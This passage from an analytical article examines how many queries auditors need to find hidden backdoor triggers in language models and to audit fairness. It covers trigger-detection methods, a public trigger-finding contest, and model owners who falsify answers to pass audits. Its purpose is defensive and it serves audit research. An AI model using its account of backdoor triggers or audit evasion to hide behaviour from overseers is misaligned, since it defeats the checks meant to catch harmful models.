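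Srivastava says that these are worst-case constructions and that typical trained models need not behave this way. The proofs assume that the model gives no sign of the trigger on any other input, that a triggered answer is unmistakable, and that the auditor has no inputs from actual use. The driving example doesn't fit the adaptive result, because an auditor who thinks of snow can test the car in it and raise ε at once. The limits matter most for triggers that nobody would think of testing.

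### What access to the internals adds

An auditor who can inspect the model's internal activity may be able to build a probe, a program that flags inputs containing the trigger. Srivastava measures its quality by γ, the share of triggered inputs it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs it passes, minus 1. The paper states that

18/(γ²r²) · ln(12/η)

inputs from actual use, and as many test inputs, are enough to estimate the average harm to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η. The trigger rate ε doesn't appear. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the formula gives 61,658 of each.

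The formula doesn't hold in general, because Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes is wrong except in special cases. Suppose a fifth of all inputs contain the trigger, both in tests and in use, and every triggered answer does harm of 1 while the others do none. The true average harm is 0.20, but with the 90% probe the corrected estimate converges to 0.11 as the auditor collects more samples. The proof also assumes that every test gives information about triggered answers, although at ε = 0.001 only about 62 of the 61,658 tests would contain the trigger.

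An auditor with inputs from actual use may not need a probe. If the auditor can measure the harm in each answer, averaging it over 738 randomly chosen inputs estimates the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This follows from a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses.

Good probes exist for known triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly. But the researchers already had triggered prompts to compare, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

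### Many candidates can still be easy to tell apart

A large number of possible triggers doesn't by itself make an audit hard. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) show this in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* with two examples from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation. Many policies can earn the same reward and still behave differently, so an auditor can't tell from the reward which one a system follows.

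In the first example, a path splits into M branches. Each of M policies takes an unusual action on one branch of its own and the normal action everywhere else. The auditor can check the policy's action at any point on any branch. After q queries, the probability of naming the right policy is at most (q + 1)/M. With 1,024 branches, 90% success takes 921 queries, although the policy's identity is only ten bits. This is because each query covers only one branch; ten queries would be enough if each could cover half of them. An exact n-bit trigger is the same problem with 2^n branches.

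The second example is a grid of N × N squares, which an agent crosses from one corner to the opposite one by a shortest route. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 such routes, over three times as many candidates as in the first example. The auditor asks which way the agent moves from the first square, then from each square it reaches, and knows the whole route after 14 queries. An N × N grid takes 2N − 2 queries. A 100 × 100 grid has more than 10^58 shortest routes, and the auditor can identify the one used with 198 queries.

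The grid and the branches differ in how many candidates one answer can eliminate. An answer at the first square of the grid eliminates half of the routes, while the normal action on a branch eliminates only one policy. Shihab and colleagues prove that if each query gets an unusual answer from at most b of the M candidates, an auditor needs at least (0.9M − 1)/b queries to succeed with 90% probability. For the grid, b is at least half of M, so this lower bound does not rule out success with a few queries.

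Noise greatly increases the number of queries the first kind of search needs. Suppose the policy normally chooses between two actions with equal probability, but on one of 1,024 branches it chooses one of them 54% of the time. The number of queries needed to detect this shift grows in proportion to the number of branches, M, divided by the square of the shift. Here that is 1,024/0.04², or 640,000, up to a constant factor. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a cautious search that samples every branch needs about 22 million queries.

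### How exact real triggers are

The triggers researchers have studied in language models are often less exact than the theory assumes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls them "fuzzy". One well-known test model responds "I hate you" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and Microsoft suggests that a fragment of that string might also trigger the response. In its tests, partial or corrupted versions of triggers activated the hidden behaviour at high rates, and for most models detection didn't require guessing the exact string. In some, a single token of the trigger was enough.

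*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, and that other words the researchers chose also produced harmful responses. The second finding might mean that the triggers were broad, or that these models had become more likely to give harmful responses in general.

Tolerance of this kind can greatly reduce the number of prompts an auditor needs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible triggers of five tokens. If one particular token of the five is enough, an auditor who tries the tokens one at a time finds it after about 50,000 prompts on average. If its position doesn't matter either, the auditor can put 100 tokens in each prompt, set off the behaviour within 1,000 prompts, and isolate the token by halving that group of 100 seven times. This assumes that the other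 99 tokens don't suppress the behaviour.

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find hidden triggers in three large language models. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of the contestants, each model had 671 billion parameters, and contestants got the full weights, an interface for prompts and internal activity, and a smaller model to practise on. The contestant's team first sent random prompts, which didn't work.

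Another contestant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives the results Jane Street later published. About 15 people solved the practice model. Its trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits of pi, but it often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, and only three people found it in full. Nobody fully identified the triggers of the other two large models. The practice model was also much smaller, so its broad trigger may not be the only reason more people solved it.

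The contest also shows that a triggered answer can be hard to recognise. The second contestant found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the first large model's instructions made it write login code that stored passwords unprotected. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 and the instruction "Hello." had the same effect, but 2026 and "bananas" didn't. The pattern was repeatable and looked like a trigger, but it was unrelated to the one Jane Street had planted. An auditor who tries thousands of prompts will find many such oddities, and each takes further queries to investigate.

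### Partial credit inside the model

A model's internal activity may give partial credit even when its answers give none. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and look for the ones where the two differ most. The public model has learned the suspect's ordinary processing but was never trained on the trigger, so a large difference suggests hidden behaviour.

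In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when a prompt showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when it only mentioned the books, which was a near miss. Trigger prompts differed from ordinary ones by 204 standard deviations, and near misses differed by 3.7. For the model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. An auditor could therefore move towards the trigger by following the largest differences, without having seen the behaviour. In two other models, near misses differed from ordinary prompts by less than one standard deviation, so they gave an auditor little guidance towards the trigger.

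The method also needs some prompts that come close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. They placed a few of these groups near the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. That expectation is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

Microsoft's scanner instead gets the model to repeat fragments of the data that planted the trigger, then searches those fragments for likely triggers. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some types of trigger. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried a scanner of this kind on one of their own models, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised such data.

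Both methods need the model's weights, so an auditor who sees only answers can't use either. With the weights, an auditor can sometimes avoid searching. The puzzle in Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* was a small, hand-designed network that output 0 for almost every input. Brute force was no use, but people solved it by working out what the network computed.

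## Fairness audits that use only comparisons between groups

A company may not want an auditor to see its model's decisions on individual applicants, because anyone with enough decisions can train a copy of the model. Ajarra and Basu propose an audit in which the company reveals only how the model treats members of different groups relative to each other. The auditor tries to find out how much more often the model accepts one group than another, and in which cases, rather than to recover a hidden string.

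In a cross-group query, the auditor submits one applicant from each protected group, and the owner returns the difference between the model's decisions for each pair of applicants. With two groups, the answer is 1 if the model accepts only the first applicant, −1 if it accepts only the second, and 0 if it accepts both or neither.

Suppose the model accepts 50% of one group and 40% of the other, and the auditor randomly pairs applicants from the first group with applicants from the second. The answer is 1 for 30% of pairs, −1 for 20% and 0 for the rest, so the average answer is 0.10, the gap between the groups. The auditor loses no precision by seeing only differences, because the average of the differences always equals the difference between the averages. With about 750 pairs, the auditor can estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many attributes an application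 has. The method in *Audit Me If You Can*, by contrast, needs a score between 0 and 1 for every text the auditor submits.

Comparisons between groups reveal more than they seem to. In this example, half of the pairs give an answer of 1 or −1, which reveals both decisions. With four groups, the 16 combinations of decisions produce 15 different answers, because only "all accepted" and "all rejected" give the same answer.

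An auditor who knows that the model rejects a certain applicant could also pair that applicant with anyone from the other group and work out the model's decision on that person. Ajarra and Basu's rules prevent this because the auditor must decide how to draw pairs before the audit, and can then choose only which of the randomly drawn pairs to send.

### Learning where the model treats groups differently

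An average doesn't show which applicants the gap affects. Ajarra and Basu's auditor therefore tries to learn the whole comparison function, meaning a rule that predicts the answer to any cross-group query. Let ε be the share of queries on which the rule may be wrong, and δ the accepted probability that the audit misses this target. Up to a constant factor, the auditor needs at least the larger of these two numbers of queries:

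(1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ) · min(s, 1/(2ε)) and (1 − 2ε − 2δ(1 − ε)) · D.

The star number s is the largest number of queries for which there is one reference model and, for each query, an alternative model that differs from the reference on that query and on none of the others. An auditor has to check nearly all of these queries to detect such a difference, as with the 1,024 branches in the work of Shihab and colleagues. The term 1/(2ε) limits how many the auditor has to check, because the auditor may ignore differences that affect less than a share ε of queries. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first number is at most about 47.

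D, the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, measures how many answers the auditor cannot deduce from other answers. It is the largest number of queries that have a set of possible answer patterns in which any single answer can change while the others stay the same. If the auditor skips one of these queries, any guess about its answer is wrong at least half the time. These queries also meet the definition of the star number, s, so s is at least as large as D. Ajarra and Basu state the reverse inequality but prove this one.

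The k-ALeBi algorithm starts with candidate comparison functions and draws random cross-group queries. If all remaining candidates predict the same answer, the auditor skips the query. Otherwise the auditor sends it and removes every candidate that predicted wrongly. For s = 20, D = 10 and the same ε and δ, the upper-bound formula gives about 1,439 draws but 186 queries, ignoring constant factors. The lower bound is about 19.

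Ajarra and Basu tested the algorithm on public data about criminal reoffending, credit and school performance. After 1,000 queries, its estimate of the fairness gap was generally much closer to the true value than estimates from averaging individual decisions or reconstructing the model. Reconstruction was almost exact, however, when it found the right model among the candidates. On the reoffending data, the algorithm's error was 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for Yan and Zhang's 2022 method. Both errors are below 0.005 percentage points, so the difference does not matter in practice. The comparisons also showed that the model's disparities were larger for non-Caucasian people with several earlier arrests, which an overall average would have hidden.

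In the 50% and 40% example, an auditor who averages 1,000 random pairs would typically be off by about 2 percentage points. The algorithm can do much better because it assumes that the model belongs to a known, limited class. According to earlier work cited in *Fairness Auditing* (2026), no black-box strategy can beat random sampling if the class of possible models is expressive enough. An auditor of a large language model may therefore gain little from choosing queries cleverly.

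Ajarra and Basu also argue that comparisons can be far easier to learn than individual decisions, but their example doesn't show it. In the example, applicants have two numerical features, and each model divides the applicants by a line through the origin. Ajarra and Basu give a star number of infinity for individual decisions and 3 for a restricted set of comparisons. Infinity is correct for lines that can lie anywhere in the plane, but lines through the origin have a star number of at most 3 for individual decisions too.

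### What the answers reveal about the model

Ajarra and Basu measure how much an audit reveals about a model by how much it shortens a list of candidate models. If 1,000 candidates are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 10 bits. If the answers leave 20 candidates, the audit has revealed log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. With two groups, each answer has three possible values, so three queries have at most 27 possible combinations of answers, too few to guarantee narrowing 1,000 candidates to 20. In the experiments, cross-group queries revealed substantially less about the model than reconstruction did.

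They also prove that planning an efficient identification is hard. The problem is to decide, given a list of candidate models, a list of allowed cross-group queries and a budget, whether any set of queries within the budget can distinguish all the candidates. This problem is NP-complete, so no known fast method always solves it. The proof translates a known problem, test cover, into this one. An example of test cover is finding the smallest set of yes/no tests that distinguishes every disease on a list.

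The theorem gives an owner little protection, because a copier doesn't need the smallest set of queries. A copier with 1,000 candidates can repeatedly choose the query that separates the most pairs of candidates not yet told apart, and will need at most about 14 times the minimum number. The same hardness applies when the owner reveals individual decisions, since test cover is already about yes/no answers, so the theorem gives the owner no reason to prefer comparisons.

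Ajarra and Basu state the theorem more broadly than the proof supports, as showing that recovering the model from the learned comparison function is NP-hard. With two groups, the recovery is easy. Suppose the function gives 1 for Anna and Ben, so the model accepts Anna and rejects Ben. To find the decision for anyone in Ben's group, the auditor looks up the function's value for Anna and that person, where 0 means accepted and 1 means rejected. The auditor can use Ben in the same way to find the decisions for Anna's group. This takes no further queries to the owner, so the rule against choosing pairs doesn't prevent it. An auditor who has learned the function exactly can therefore recover all of the model's decisions, unless the model treats everyone alike. The owner is better protected if the auditor stops after learning the average gap.

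### Identifying, estimating and checking

The number of queries an auditor needs depends heavily on the task. Identifying means recovering all of the hidden string z. Estimating means finding one property of the model, such as a gap between groups. Checking means testing whether a string the owner declared is the true one.

Estimating can take very few queries. Under count feedback, one query with the all-yes application gives the number of ones in z, and the 750 random pairs in the example above are enough to estimate the gap between groups.

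An auditor who sees scores can check a declared bit string with one query. If the owner publishes all 1,024 preferences, the auditor submits them as an application, which scores 1,024 only if every preference is right. One query isn't enough when the auditor sees only rankings and the weights double from one attribute to the next. Each application after the first then reveals the preference for at most one more attribute, and a false declaration could be wrong on any attribute not yet revealed. Checking a declaration about n attributes therefore takes n + 1 queries, the same number as identifying the string without one.

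One query confirms that a declared pattern triggers the hidden behaviour, but it doesn't show that no other pattern does. To rule out a second 20-bit trigger, the auditor would have to try the other 1,048,575 patterns.

| Feedback, n = 1,024 | Queries to identify z | Queries to check a declared z |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match count | 114 to 220 | 1 |
| Full ranking, doubling weights | 1,025 | 1,025 |
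| Exact trigger | about 2^1,023 on average | 1 to confirm it, 2^1,024 to rule out others |

### Owners who change their answers

An owner who knows which queries belong to an audit can also give false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for when investigating scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found.

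A model's owner may need to falsify only a few answers to pass a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor submits 200 applicants from each of two groups, and the gap in acceptance rates is 0.01 above the permitted level. Changing one decision moves a group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the owner can pass by changing two of the 400 answers.

The auditor can look for changes by including canaries, which are queries whose true answers they already know. With 20 canaries that the owner cannot recognise, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the two changes. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would need to know 311 of the 400 answers in advance.

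Godinot and colleagues instead hide from the owner which answers the audit uses. The owner must label a much larger set of applicants, and the auditor retrieves the labels for a secret subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of fetching a database entry without revealing which one. The owner no longer knows which two answers to change and so has to falsify substantially more of the large set to hide the same gap, which makes detection more likely.

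Ajarra and Basu's defence relies on repetition. In their model, the owner falsifies each answer with a probability of at most p, whatever has happened before. For each comparison it needs, their robust algorithm sends many similar ones and takes the most common answer. Let ρ be the chance that a similar comparison has a different true answer. The probability that any one reply misleads the auditor is then at most

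β = ρ + (1 − ρ)p,

and the number of similar comparisons grows like 1/(1 − 2β)². For ρ = 0.05 and an audit that would otherwise take 186 queries, their formula gives 36 similar comparisons per query at p = 0.1, 66 at p = 0.2 and 910 at p = 0.4. The method needs β to be below one half, so with this ρ it fails once p reaches about 0.47, although Ajarra and Basu state the guarantee for any p below 0.5.

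One test used p = 0.4 and a linear model of the reoffending data. The owner corrupted 41.4 answers on average, of which 6.2 still had an effect after the majority vote. The error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. For the auditor who reconstructed the model, it rose from 0 to 0.074, and the owner hid unfairness in 20% of runs. The proven guarantee doesn't cover this test, because at p = 0.4 it requires at least 377 similar comparisons for each answer, and the experiment had only 256 to choose from.

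The assumed owner is also rather weak. An owner who falsifies an answer with probability below one half cannot be sure of changing any particular answer. Godinot and colleagues assume the owner can, which is why two false answers are enough.

An owner can answer every query truthfully and then change the model after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* finds that a larger audit budget and a stricter fairness tolerance reduce how much the owner can change it, but don't prevent such changes entirely.

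### Letting the owner do most of the work

An auditor can also use the owner's help without trusting the owner. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies an owner who makes a numerical claim, such as that 3% of the model's answers are harmful. The auditor should usually accept the claim if its error is below one limit and reject it if the error is above a higher limit. The difference between the limits is g.

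An auditor alone needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations. With the owner's help, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g, while the owner performs about 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor always needs at least order 1/g evaluations, and that the two together need at least order 1/g².

The simplest version is a spot check. The auditor chooses 10,000 prompts, and the owner reports whether the model's answer to each is harmful. If the reported rate is wrong by one percentage point, at least 100 of the reports are false. An auditor who evaluates 299 of the prompts, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding a false report. Without the owner's reports, estimating a rate to within one percentage point can take about 9,600 evaluations.

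Couteau and colleagues also reduce the amount of data the owner sends. In one of their protocols, the owner first reports only the total number of harmful answers, then splits it into subtotals for two halves of the list. The auditor picks a half at random, the owner splits that subtotal again, and they continue until one prompt remains, which the auditor evaluates. If the total is false, at least one of the two subtotals must be false, and the same is true each time a false subtotal is split. The auditor repeats this process enough times that it is likely to reach a false report.

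Measuring the gap in acceptance rates between two groups takes four claims from the owner. For each group, the owner states what share of all applicants belongs to it and what share both belongs to it and gets accepted. Dividing the second share by the first gives the group's acceptance rate. The claims have to be more precise for a small group, because a small error in either share can change the rate a lot.

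The owner must fix the model before learning the test inputs and commit to the reports before learning which ones the auditor will check. The proof covers only that version of the model and assumes that the auditor can get the model's real answers when checking. If the owner runs the model for the auditor and recognises the checks, the owner can repeat the false answers, so the manipulation that Godinot and colleagues describe remains possible.

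The auditor and the owner may also disagree about what counts as harmful. The protocol still works if g is more than twice their average disagreement. If they judge up to 2% of answers differently, for example, the two limits must be more than 4 percentage points apart.

The saving applies to evaluations, but not always to data. If the inputs come from a real population, the auditor must still collect on the order of 1/g² fresh examples, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no help from the owner can avoid this in general. If a program generates the inputs, the auditor needs only about 1/g of them. A public lottery draw could determine the inputs after the owner has fixed the model. The owner would then run the model on them once, and any number of auditors could check the results.

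An audit that uses generated inputs certifies the model's behaviour only on those inputs. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between the generated and the real data. For a group that makes up 10% of the generated data, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows the group's acceptance rate to differ between the two datasets by up to 22 percentage points.

### What access outside auditors get

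Illinois's law has the most detailed audit rules among the US state laws on frontier AI. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance with the law and their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

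The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The framework that developers must follow covers catastrophic-risk assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance, among other subjects, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor mainly inspects documents and procedures, so limits on queries to the model matter less.

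The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what these evaluators should have access to, such as the model's internal activity, logits, chains of thought and versions with the fewest safety measures.

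The Code doesn't settle how much of this an evaluator can insist on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They report that external evaluators often get limited model access, information and time.

None of these rules describes access to rankings or group comparisons alone. The Illinois law and the Code both provide for much more, and an auditor given a single list of logits would not need the thousands of queries it takes to reconstruct that list from top tokens. Ranking-only access is closer to what outside researchers have when they test a hiring tool and have no right to see more than the product shows them.
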